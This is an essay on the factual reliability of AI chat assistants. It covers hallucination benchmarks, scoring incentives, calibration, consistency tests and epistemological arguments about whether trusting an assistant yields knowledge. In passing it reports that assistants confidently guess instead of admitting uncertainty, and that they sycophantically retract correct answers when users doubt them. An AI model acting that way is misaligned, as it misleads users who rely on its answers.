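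A claim can be true and still count against the assistant because the official answer doesn't mention it, so a score of 0.87 doesn't mean that 87% of the claims were true. But the scoring may also be generous. Claude 4.5 Haiku made almost 17 more claims on average than the official answer contained. If that answer had ten facts, it would have to support about 20 of Haiku's 27 claims for a score of 0.87, so the judge was probably giving credit for the same fact several times.

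The spread of the scores is more informative than the averages. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 but a mean of only 0.81, so most of its answers were nearly perfect and a minority were very bad. If 85% of the answers had scored 0.95 and the rest zero, the mean and standard deviation would both have been close to those Majithia and colleagues report. Some of the very low scores may be the judge's mistakes, but others reflect serious errors in the answers. The Open Data Institute describes one error that might stop a carer who believed it from ever applying for Guardian's Allowance. According to an answer from a small open OpenAI model, someone raising a child whose parents had died could get the allowance only if they were the guardian of a child who had died.

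### The newest models

Most of these figures describe models that developers have since replaced. The fastest measured improvement is on hard factual questions answered without search. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,000 such questions for *AA-Omniscience*, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering, and meant them to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. They told the models that abstaining was better than being wrong. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1, and an abstention or partly right answer 0. The final score is the average multiplied by 100, so a model that is right as often as it is wrong scores zero.

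In November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and no model answered more than 39% of the questions correctly. During 2026 the top score on the company's leaderboard rose to 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 67 and 79% of answers correct, so about 12% of its answers are wrong. The real improvement is probably larger than the rise in scores, because the company removed questions that had become too easy.

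These results supersede the 2025 finding that leading models were wrong about as often as they were right on such questions. We can't infer from them how much the news or public-service figures have improved, because a model that can reproduce more expert facts from its training text may still rely on an old article when someone asks about this week's events. The BBC's part of the EBU study suggests some progress on news. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% in December 2024 to 25% in the early summer of 2025, although the BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first round and free versions in the second.

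Developers publish their own scores, which need some care to interpret. OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's results as "the maximum at any effort", meaning the model's best score at any setting for how long it reasons, so a user who leaves the assistant on its default setting may not get the advertised performance. Two Stanford researchers complained in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) that the accompanying technical document did not always properly explain how the company had run its tests.

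### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the variation comes from the difficulty of the questions. OpenAI checked a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations with browsing on and found that 4.5% of the claims GPT-5 made in its reasoning mode were wrong. When Jackson and colleagues gave GPT-5 their expert questions without search, about 49% of its answers were wrong. Both figures could be accurate, because people mostly ask about things that many pages discuss, while test makers leave out questions that every model gets right. Some testers also try to mislead the assistant. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), for example, tests chatbots with false claims already spreading online.

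The definition of a failure matters at least as much. If each claim an assistant makes has a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others, an answer with five claims will contain an error about 10% of the time, and an answer with twenty claims about 33% of the time. A test like Forum AI's, which fails an answer for any factual error, will therefore give a lower score to an assistant that makes more claims per answer, even if each claim is just as likely to be true. Some of the errors that Forum AI counted were stock prices that were off by a few dollars. Another was Gemini's statement that certain health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65–67%, when the approved average rise was about 22%. Either error is enough to fail an answer, but the second would matter far more to someone choosing an insurance plan.

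OpenAI counted GPT-5's errors both by claim and by answer. The answers had about seven correct claims each, and 4.5% of all claims were wrong, which works out to roughly one false claim for every three answers. Only 4.8% of the answers contained a major error, so most of the false claims must have been minor, unless many of them fell in the same few answers. Neither rate measures what the carer wants to know, which is how often the figure she asked for is wrong.

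Search changes the number and kind of mistakes an assistant makes, because the pages it retrieves may be out of date. In the EBU study, Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. It also named Francis as the current pope in an answer that gave the date of his death. A rate measured without search, like those for the gov.uk questions, may therefore understate how accurate an assistant is when it finds the right notice, and it leaves out retrieval errors.

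Users can't tell from an assistant's name which model they are talking to. ChatGPT users had access to both GPT-4o and GPT-5 within the same year, but in OpenAI's sample, 20.6% of GPT-4o's answers had a major error, more than four times GPT-5's share.

### Why a model guesses

Assistants rarely decline to answer. In the EBU study they refused 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), and in the gov.uk test no model abstained more than 1.4% of the time unless the researchers first showed it sample answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that begins with the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text.

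Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern. Nothing else about the stranger helps anyone work out the date, so a model that has hardly seen it in training cannot distinguish it from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors by using the model as a classifier, labelling a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability and invalid otherwise. They show that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate when it classifies true and false statements this way, minus some terms that are usually small. When there is no pattern to learn, the model classifies statements badly and therefore also makes many errors when it writes. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains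 no mistakes.

Such a model could still learn to say "I don't know" in later training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of the ten popular language model tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave only partial credit. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average, while abstaining scores 0. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, the same guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so abstaining is better.

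Two hypothetical assistants each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one guesses, with a 20% chance of being right each time, and the other says it doesn't know.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that guesses | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68 | 36 |
| Assistant that abstains | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

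A developer who wants to top an ordinary leaderboard will prefer the assistant that guesses, but a user who believes whatever she reads will get 32 false beliefs from it and none from the other assistant.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns it *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75%, and 9 at 90%. The threshold could be higher for a test of medical advice than for a pub quiz.

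The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from the tests. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses this account alongside two others. One relies on a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some possible inputs. Kalai and colleagues answer that a system could avoid hallucination entirely by looking up a fixed list of facts, doing sums on a calculator and otherwise saying "I don't know". Such a system would be of little use as a general assistant.

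The other explanation is that the bluffing comes from the people who rate answers during training. This is harder to separate from the one based on test scoring because, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes, raters' preference for confident answers rewards bluffing just as test scoring does. If the raters are the main cause, new scoring rules for leaderboards will achieve little unless developers also change what they reward in training.

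The trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors appears in current models. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. A test that counted only correct answers would rank it above Mythos 5.

### Whether confidence matches accuracy

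A user could cope with a fairly high error rate if the assistant showed which answers were doubtful. A source is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is different from accuracy. An assistant that is right 30% of the time and labels every answer "30% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but the labels don't help the user tell its good answers from its bad ones.

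Models have some information about their own uncertainty. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training but less so after the later stage that made it a usable assistant. These results concern the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers. Users normally see only the model's sentences, and training can make those sound equally sure whatever the probabilities are.

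The journalists in the EBU study complained about this. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that it had happened and suggested that the user was thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. In February 2026, the second International AI Safety Report concluded that "even leading models continue to give confident but incorrect answers at significant rates", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

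Another way to test a model's confidence is to see when it answers and when it abstains. On Jackson and colleagues' expert questions, a wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right one raises it, so answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. In 2025 GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and 49% incorrectly. Since it was wrong more often than right, it must have answered many questions on which it had less than an even chance, despite the instruction to abstain when unsure.

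Newer models do better, and some often abstain. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on questions in 12 languages, drawn from Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language. It was wrong on 12.1% and said it was unsure on 55.2%, according to hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's own report. Claude Fable 5.2 now gives more than six right answers for every wrong one on the expert questions. That average doesn't show whether its least certain answers are reliable, and there is some reason to doubt them. It doesn't give a fully correct answer to 21% of the questions, and on more than half of those it answers wrongly rather than giving a partial answer or admitting that it doesn't know.

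Artificial Analysis calls this last proportion the hallucination rate, and the lowest at present is 4%, for a version of Gemini 4. A model with a low rate seldom gives a false answer when it lacks the right one, but it may still answer few questions correctly. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone.

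## Whether a usually correct assistant can still be an unsafe source

Suppose a woman holds one of the ten million tickets in a lottery. The draw has taken place, and she believes her ticket lost because the odds against it were so long. Her belief is almost certainly true, yet most philosophers would deny that she knows it. If she reads the winning numbers in a respected newspaper, she does know that it lost, even though newspapers probably misprint lottery numbers more than once in ten million times. So a very high chance of being right doesn't seem to be enough for knowledge, though a somewhat lower chance sometimes is.

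Pritchard uses a lottery example to argue that chat assistants don't give knowledge to users who simply trust them, even if the assistants are nearly always right. In his view, someone who reads in a newspaper that their ticket lost has a safe belief, meaning one that could not easily have been false. Believing that the ticket lost because of the odds is unsafe, since the belief would have been false if a few coloured balls had fallen slightly differently. He thinks a belief based on an assistant's word is unsafe too.

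### What makes a belief safe

Philosophers usually explain "easily" in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. A world is close to the actual one if little would have to change to bring it about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares three definitions. For Ernest Sosa, a belief is safe if it is true in every close world in which the person holds it on the same basis. Pritchard requires it to be true in all of the closest such worlds but only in most of the other close ones. Timothy Williamson rules out error in every close world, including errors about similar matters on a similar basis.

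Bertrand Russell's stopped clock is an example of unsafe belief under all three definitions. A man looks at a clock that shows noon and believes that it is noon. He is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. His belief is unsafe because he would have formed a false belief in the same way if he had looked a few minutes sooner. He is right by veritic luck, which the safety condition rules out.

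Sosa's and Williamson's definitions of safety give different results for Pat, who draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is written on them. Pat draws "oranges are fruits", but could as easily have drawn "America is a province of Australia". On Sosa's definition, Pat's belief about oranges is safe because oranges are fruits in every close world. On Williamson's, it is unsafe because the same method could easily have given Pat a different, false belief. Someone who believes whatever an assistant writes is in much the same position as Pat. Williamson's definition suits assistants better, since on Sosa's any true answer to a sum would be safe, even if the assistant had in effect chosen it at random.

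Safety is easy to confuse with sensitivity, which Robert Nozick proposed as a condition for knowledge in 1981. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it, on the same basis, had it been false. Suppose a model without web access answers that the capital of France is Paris. Had France moved its capital to Lyon last month, the model would still have answered Paris. If that is the nearest way for the answer to have been false, a user who believes the answer has an insensitive belief. Her belief is still safe, because such a move could not easily have happened.

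A belief can also be sensitive without being safe. In one of Alvin Goldman's examples, Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer that happens to correctly read 38°C. In the nearest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it. So her belief is sensitive, but the thermometer could easily have misled her on a similar occasion.

### Why safety depends on the basis

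Another of Nozick's examples shows why both conditions mention a basis. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he had been ill, her family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, and she would have believed them. That false belief would have come from what they told her, so it doesn't count against what she learns by looking at him. A carer's belief that a benefit pays £90 a week may likewise be unsafe while it rests on an assistant's word, and become safe once she reads the figure in the government's notice.

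It is less clear how narrowly to describe a basis. Reliabilists have the same difficulty in choosing a type of process. Williamson describes bases very narrowly. Inferring from a ring that someone is married is one basis if that person always wears the ring and another if they often take it off, even if the observer can't tell the difference. By the same reasoning, a figure that an assistant took from the right official notice has a different basis from one it produced from its weights, even if the carer reads the same sentence. Pritchard treats "the AI said so" as a single basis, and much of his argument depends on that choice.

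### The parachute and the argument

Pritchard separates safety from reliability with the example of a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that brings it close to failing every time someone pulls the cord. He counts it as reliable but unsafe, and says that nobody should trust it. He points out that skydivers carry a reserve parachute, even though main parachutes don't often fail, so that a jump could not easily end with neither one opening.

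The example doesn't isolate safety very well, because a 1% chance of death is reason enough to refuse any parachute. A better test would compare a sturdy design with a fragile one. The sturdy design fails once in a thousand jumps because of an occasional manufacturing fault, while the fragile one comes close to failing on every jump but fails only once in a million. Most skydivers would surely choose the fragile one. So when people decide what to rely on, the probability of failure may matter more than how close each success comes to failure.

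Pritchard has a better case that knowledge requires safety. He asks the reader to imagine that an acquaintance tears up your lottery ticket after thinking only about the odds. You would be appalled, and you would protest that they didn't know it was a losing ticket. His argument about AI then runs roughly as follows:

1. Trusting a source of information is appropriate only if the source could not easily be wrong, and a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false.
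2. Generative AI is indifferent to whether what it produces is true.
3. Because it is indifferent, it can easily produce falsehoods, even if most of its answers are true.
4. So trusting generative AI is inappropriate, and a belief that rests only on its word is not knowledge.

Pritchard's argument does not depend on his separate claim that generative AI has no beliefs. He supports the second premise with hallucinations, including invented sources, and borrows the phrase "epistemic indifference" from Johan Fredrikzon. A human expert who gives a wrong answer was trying either to give a right one or to deceive. Pritchard thinks neither is true of an assistant that hallucinates, because it usually withdraws the statement as soon as the user objects. He infers that training has made accuracy the default for the assistant's answers but not a requirement.

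His example of how easily things go wrong is a system that describes pictures. It can describe one image correctly and get another completely wrong, even when the two differ only in some pixels and look identical to a person.

Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge with the help of AI. A user who expects hallucinations and checks for them has a new basis for her belief, and that basis can be safe. He also leaves open whether developers could make a future system safe enough to trust.

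The weakest step is the inference from indifference to unsafety. A pocket calculator is indifferent to truth, yet its answers to sums are about as safe as any. A witness who cares a great deal about the truth may still have a terrible memory. Safety depends on how firmly the process that produces an answer ties it to the facts, and indifference doesn't determine that. The third premise therefore needs separate evidence about how easily an assistant's true answers could have been false.

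### Whether knowledge needs safety

Juan Comesaña's *Unsafe Knowledge* (2005) offers a counterexample to the first premise. Andy is giving a Halloween party at a house that is hard to find, so he has hired Judy to stand at a crossroads and send guests down the left-hand road. He doesn't want Michael to come. If Judy sees Michael, she must give him the same directions as everyone else and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house down the right-hand road. One guest nearly comes disguised as Michael but changes his mind at the last moment. Judy tells him that the party is down the left-hand road, and he believes her.

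Comesaña holds that this guest knows where the party is, although his belief could easily have been false. If he had worn the disguise, Judy would have said the same thing and Andy would have moved the party. A defender of safety can reply that the guest's belief would then have had a different basis, the word of someone who took him for Michael. Anyone who describes bases as narrowly as Williamson does can give this reply, but it is awkward for Pritchard. If he gives it, a defender of assistants can say that an answer about a well-documented fact has a different basis from an answer about an obscure one. Hallucinations about obscure facts would then be no reason to call the well-documented answer unsafe.

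Williamson thinks that nobody on either side can decide which cases are similar enough to count without relying on some view about who has knowledge. If he is right, safety may help to explain why an assistant's users lack knowledge, but it can't prove that they lack it to someone who disagrees.

Piller (2017), in *Beware of Safety*, makes the more basic objection that people who want the truth have no reason to want safe beliefs. An inquirer wants a belief that fits the world, just as someone buying shoes wants shoes that fit their feet. Wanting a particular belief to be true is instead a wish about the world, like wanting feet that fit a particular shoe. Someone who expects peace talks to fail has no interest, as an inquirer, in their failing. Piller concludes that we should want to be safe from error, which means being able to get the right answer whatever it turns out to be.

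The difference matters to the carer. Suppose the government has paid the same rate for years and has never considered changing it. If an assistant gives the rate from its weights, its answer could not easily have been false. But it would have given the same answer if the rate had risen last month, so she can't use it to find out whether the rate has risen. An assistant that reliably finds and reads the current notice would give her the right figure either way. If Piller is right, Pritchard's first premise fails, but assistants still face a demanding standard that many answers from the weights don't meet.

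### Robust reliability and human sources

S. Orestis Palermos argued in *Could Reliability Naturally Imply Safety?* (2015) that reliable cognitive abilities are also safe, partly because of how such abilities evolve. An animal whose eyesight could easily mislead it in its normal surroundings would not survive long. Pritchard is sceptical of this claim, but says it does not affect his argument because he uses "reliability" to mean only the proportion of right answers.

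That answers Palermos, but assistants might still be reliable in the more robust sense. Developers select models somewhat as evolution selects animals, by keeping the ones that do well on tests. Ordinary tests often score a single attempt at each question, so a model that could easily have got the answer wrong scores as well as one that would get it right every time, however the user phrased the question. If developers selected models for answering correctly on every attempt and with every wording, a high score would come much closer to implying safety.

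The argument may also rule out learning from newspapers and human experts. Pritchard says respected newspapers go to great lengths to print the right lottery numbers. He accepts that experts make mistakes, but thinks these are unlike hallucinations because experts aren't indifferent to the truth. However, the safety condition concerns how easily a belief could have been false, whatever the cause, and a tired doctor can very easily misremember a dose.

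People also make simple mistakes more often than one might expect. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on short tasks such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a simple rule. People who tried some of the tasks without calculators or web search got 90.8% right, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% right on those tasks and close variants of them. The tasks were selected in a way that favoured the people, because the researchers chose ones that earlier models sometimes failed and dropped any that fewer than three people in four could do. On one question the researchers considered, about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty, which looks a lot like a hallucination.

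A doctor or a newspaper has colleagues or editors who catch some errors. If these checks are what make human sources safe, the relevant difference between those sources and assistants is how much checking takes place, and developers can add checks to an assistant without making it care about the truth.

### What retractions reveal

Assistants readily withdraw false statements when corrected, but this is weak evidence that they are indifferent to the truth, because people who care about the truth do the same. Withdrawing true statements just as readily would be stronger evidence. Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that the assistants of that time often did this, apologising for correct answers when a user merely expressed doubt.

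That gives Pritchard some support, since an assistant that abandons truths and falsehoods alike is responding to the user rather than the facts. But it doesn't show that the original answer was fragile. A timid student may drop every answer when the teacher frowns, even after working each one out correctly. Developers have since replaced the models that Sharma and colleagues tested, so current models may behave differently.

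Research on what happens inside models is evidence against the view that they are completely indifferent to truth. The findings about calibration and activations suggest that a model may have information about whether an answer is true and still produce a confident falsehood, because its training did not teach it to use that information. Kelly and colleagues found something similar in 132 failures on simple text procedures, most by small models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

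Models also differ in how often they express doubt. Some do so often, which is hard to reconcile with indifference to accuracy. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers did not count how often the models hedged when they were right, so these figures don't show whether hedging is a useful warning. Still, the models differ too much to support a premise about generative AI in general.

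### Two assistants that are right 98% of the time

Two assistants with the same accuracy can differ in how safe their answers are. Suppose two assistants answer the same 1,000 questions and each is right 98% of the time. The fixed-error assistant always gets the same 20 questions wrong, while the random-error assistant has a 2% chance of getting any question wrong each time someone asks it. A tester who asks every question once will find about 20 errors from each. If she goes through the whole list ten times, the random-error assistant will get about 180 different questions wrong at least once, while the fixed-error assistant will still miss only the same 20.

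| | Fixed-error assistant | Random-error assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per round of 1,000 questions | 20 | about 20 |
| Questions right in all ten rounds | 980 | about 817 |
| Questions sometimes right and sometimes wrong | 0 | about 183 |
| Questions wrong in all ten rounds | 20 | 0 |

Suppose that both assistants correctly tell the carer that the benefit pays £90. The fixed-error assistant would have given that figure however many times she asked. The random-error assistant could have given her a wrong one if only the software had drawn a different token. If she relied on the random-error assistant, she is like the woman with the lottery ticket, so Pritchard would presumably deny that she knows the rate.

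Whether a one-in-fifty chance makes an error "close" is debatable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if any chance of happening made an error close, nobody would know anything about the future. Yet people say they know that sixty golfers won't all score a hole-in-one on the same hole. One proposal counts an error as close only if it has a high chance of happening, and by that standard the random-error assistant's answer might well be safe.

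Williamson thinks of safety as the absence of any close possibility of error, not as a small risk of error. Many small risks add up to a large one, whereas a person who is safe from each of the people who might shoot her is safe from being shot. He also denies that probabilities determine which possibilities are close, so on his view the 2% figure doesn't settle whether the assistant is a safe source.

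The fixed-error assistant's right answers are safe on Sosa's definition but may not be on Williamson's, depending on which 20 questions it gets wrong. If all 20 concern rates that changed last month, they have little bearing on whether an answer about the capital of France is safe. If they are scattered among ordinary questions about benefits, with no visible pattern, the carer could easily have asked one of them, just as Pat could easily have drawn a different card.

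The random-error assistant has one practical advantage, which is that the carer can reduce her risk of error by repeating the question. If she asks three times and accepts only a figure that it gives at least twice, her chance of accepting a false one falls from 2% to at most 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%, as long as the errors are independent. Her belief is then based on agreement between answers instead of on a single answer. Asking the fixed-error assistant three times leaves her chance of error at 2%.

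### What happens when testers ask again

Kelly and colleagues' results show which of these two assistants real models resemble. The researchers wrote 136 groups of four similar tasks and gave each task to each model six times. From the six results, they calculated the chance that four attempts would all be right. If *c* of the six attempts are right, that chance is the number of ways to choose four of those *c* attempts divided by 15, the number of ways to choose any four of the six. One error in six attempts lowers it from 1 to 5/15, or a third.

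The middle column below gives the share of tasks that an assistant would get right on all four attempts if every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of error, as with the random-error assistant. This share is the single-attempt score raised to the fourth power.

| Model | Right on one attempt | Right on all four, if errors were random | Right on all four, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
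| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 91.5% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 83.5% | 93.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 76.1% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 22.3% | 52.6% |

All four models are closer to the fixed-error assistant, and GPT-6.2 Astra almost matches it. When GPT-6.2 Astra gets a task wrong, it nearly always gets it wrong again. When the researchers had it reason less before answering, the share of tasks it got right on all four attempts fell to 90.7%, but the share it got right at least once stayed at 97.9%. Less reasoning made it less consistent but didn't increase the number of tasks it failed every time.

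Small changes to a task affected whether models got it right more than repeating the task did. The researchers varied the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of a picture within groups of four tasks, sometimes in ways that changed the right answer. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 92.4% chance of getting all four tasks in a group right on all four attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 had a 73.7% chance. Among the twelve best models, most groups with any failure had only one task that the model got wrong on any attempt. So a model can be right every time about one question and wrong about a very similar one, which makes the right answer less safe on Williamson's definition.

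These percentages are a poor measure of how often assistants get facts wrong. The researchers chose tasks on which earlier models had made mistakes, 58% of the tasks included a picture, and the models could not search the web. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures.

There is less evidence on factual questions. SciTechDaily's *ChatGPT was asked the same question 10 times* reports a 2025 study by Mesut Cicek and colleagues in which ChatGPT's answers kept changing. Cicek said that similar tests of other systems had given comparable results. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a later, longer test of several chatbots. Staff asked them the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for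 asylum seekers. Staff counted a chatbot as consistent if its answers stayed materially the same over time and across different wordings of a question.

Full Fact found that many of the answers were accurate, and that no chatbot repeated the central false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But answers were clearly inconsistent in "a handful of cases", and one chatbot abandoned a coherent answer. There were also recurring errors, including outdated figures given as current and rules for one part of the UK stated as if they applied everywhere. A carer in Scotland could therefore get the English rule, and asking again the next day might well not help.

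A chatbot's answer may change from one day to the next because the developer has updated the model or the search engine has found a new page, so a change doesn't show that the earlier answer was a matter of chance. In an earlier trial, Full Fact identified 39 major errors in five months, all in answers about false claims circulating online. Most of the models it asked said that an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight was real. Some chatbots corrected their errors days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others kept repeating them. A chatbot that changes its answer because someone has published a correction is a better source than one that repeats the error, even though it is less consistent.

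### What asking again cannot reveal

If the facts haven't changed, a user who gets conflicting answers to the same question learns that at least one is wrong. She learns much less from getting the same answer every time, because an assistant relying on an outdated page can give the same wrong figure every day. Asking a different assistant helps only if it makes different mistakes. In one group of four tasks from Kelly and colleagues, 15 of the 18 models failed the same task, though they rarely failed the other three.

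Asking the same question repeatedly can't rule out veritic luck either. Suppose an assistant confuses the carer's benefit with another one that also happens to pay £90. It will answer £90 and be right every time until the government changes one of the two rates. Similarly, the man with the stopped clock won't find the fault by checking it again straight away, but he will if he checks an hour later, when the right answer has changed. A tester can likewise ask an assistant about rates that have just gone up and see whether its answers go up too.

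## Search answers that are true but rest on unsafe testimony

If a speaker could easily have said something false, it seems that someone who simply took her word could just as easily have formed a false belief. Pritchard relies on this when he argues that because assistants are unsafe sources, trusting them is not a way to gain knowledge. Philosophers of testimony had already been debating this step since 2005, using examples in which one person tells another something that is true but might well have been false.

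Charlie Pelling defines safe testimony by analogy with safe belief. A true statement is safe if the speaker could not easily have made it falsely on the same basis. Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer can get a safe belief, and so perhaps knowledge, from an unsafe statement. If she can, that is a problem for the transmission view, because hearers could then learn things from speakers who did not know them.

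### The milk carton

Goldberg (2005), in *Testimonial knowledge through unsafe testimony*, argues that a hearer can gain knowledge from unsafe testimony. In his example, Frank finishes his cereal at dawn each day, pours away any milk that is left, and puts the empty carton back in the fridge until he takes the rubbish out at noon. One morning he forgets to pour the milk away. His sister Mary, who is visiting, sees the carton, assumes it is full, and tells her son Sonny that there is milk in the fridge. Frank overhears her and realises what he forgot. If he had emptied the carton as usual, he would have corrected her at once.

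Mary's statement is unsafe because on almost any other morning the carton would have been empty and she would still have said there was milk. Goldberg thinks Sonny's belief is still safe. If the carton had been empty, Frank would have said so, and Sonny would not have gone on believing there was milk. Frank is a silent monitor, a third party who would have corrected a false statement and says nothing because this one is true.

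Jennifer Lackey replied that either Sonny's belief is unsafe or it doesn't rest purely on testimony, and Pelling agrees. When Sonny first forms the belief, as soon as his mother Mary speaks, it rests on her word alone, so it is as unsafe as her statement. A few seconds later, when Frank has had his chance to object, the belief may have become safe, but by then it also rests on Frank's silence.

Madison (2020), in *On the Possibility of Knowledge through Unsafe Testimony*, agrees that the example fails but gives a different explanation. Lackey and Pelling say that Sonny's belief depends on Frank's monitoring, which is a non-testimonial act. Madison points out that Frank isn't doing anything, since he overhears Mary and remembers the milk without setting out to do either. Sonny is protected simply because Frank is there and would have spoken up.

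Madison also suggests that Frank protects Mary's statement as much as Sonny's belief. Frank is within earshot from the moment she speaks and would not have let a false statement stand, so the example may contain no unsafe testimony. This is hard to reconcile with Pelling's definition, under which testimony is unsafe if the speaker could easily have spoken falsely. Even with Frank standing next to her, Mary could easily have said something false, whether or not she took it back a second later. Frank's presence means only that a false statement could not easily have gone uncorrected.

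### The Yankees fan

*How lucky can you get?* (Goldberg, 2007) gives an example without a third party. Ralph supports the New York Yankees. When the newspapers report a win, he believes them and passes the news on. When they report a loss, wishful thinking leads him to say that the Yankees won. But he sounds more confident when a newspaper report supports him, and Joan, who knows this, believes him only when he sounds that confident. One day the Yankees win a game they could easily have lost. Ralph reads about it and confidently tells Joan. If they had lost, he would still have told her that they had won, but she would have heard that he was less confident and not believed him.

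Madison objects that Joan relies on Ralph's tone, and what she knows about it, as well as his word. Madison and Pelling add that Ralph's statement was safe anyway. It was based on a newspaper report, and newspapers could not easily get the result of a baseball game wrong.

Ralph was lucky only in the evidence he had, and that kind of luck is compatible with knowledge. Someone who happens to notice a poster for a play reading is lucky to see it, but she still knows that the reading is on. If a faulty printer had put a random date on the poster, and the date happened to be right, her belief about the date would be true by veritic luck and would not be knowledge.

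### What counts as resting on testimony

These verdicts depend on how much of a belief's support must come from testimony for the belief to count as testimonial. The strict conception requires the belief's standing, including its safety, to depend on testimony alone, while the liberal conception allows it to depend partly on other things.

In 2013 Pelling gave an example that shows why the liberal conception makes the dispute easy to settle. John phones a friend and says he can see a red barn. He is right, but he could easily have been wrong, because the area is full of fake barns that were red until yesterday. His friend knows that all the fakes are now blue, so her belief that John can see a real red barn is safe even though his statement is not. Her belief rests partly on what he told her. If that is enough to make it testimonial, then unsafe testimony can lead to safe testimonial belief.

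Pelling therefore looked for an example that met the strict conception. Farmer Fred worries constantly that Randy is trespassing. He hears a rustle in the bushes, jumps to the conclusion that it is Randy, and shouts, "Randy, you're trespassing on my land." Wild animals often rustle those bushes, so Fred could easily have shouted this when Randy was somewhere else. This time it is Randy, who hears Fred and believes him. Fred's land extends much further than his voice carries, so if Randy can hear him, Randy is trespassing. Pelling concludes that Randy's belief is safe, although it rests only on an unsafe statement.

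Madison replies that Randy's belief is safe only because of where the two men are standing and how loudly Fred shouts. If Fred had been near his boundary, Randy could have heard the same words from the neighbouring field and believed something false. Madison argues that even if Fred was never likely to be near the boundary, Fred's position still contributes to the safety of the belief, and that anything which contributes in this way is part of the belief's basis. So if Randy's belief is safe, it isn't purely testimonial. Madison concludes that nobody can get a safe belief from unsafe testimony alone.

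This argument may apply to safe testimony too. Whether a careful eyewitness could easily have been wrong also depends on facts outside her report, such as the light and her eyesight. If such facts stop a belief from being purely testimonial, then nobody gets purely testimonial knowledge from safe testimony either. Madison accepts that there may be no such knowledge and recommends the liberal conception. But then the conclusion about unsafe testimony doesn't identify a defect specific to it, since no statement can make a belief safe by itself. A hearer who believes an unsafe statement can still have a safe belief if something else would have kept her from believing the statement had it been false.

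### From the page to the user

All these examples are about people, and extending them to search answers takes some judgement because several people and programs share the role of speaker. Nikolaj Pedersen addressed AI more directly in a talk at UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), arguing that many true beliefs based on AI are not knowledge because they violate the safety condition. Like Pritchard, he drew on the mistakes that programs make about images with altered pixels, which are weak evidence about an assistant that summarises web pages.

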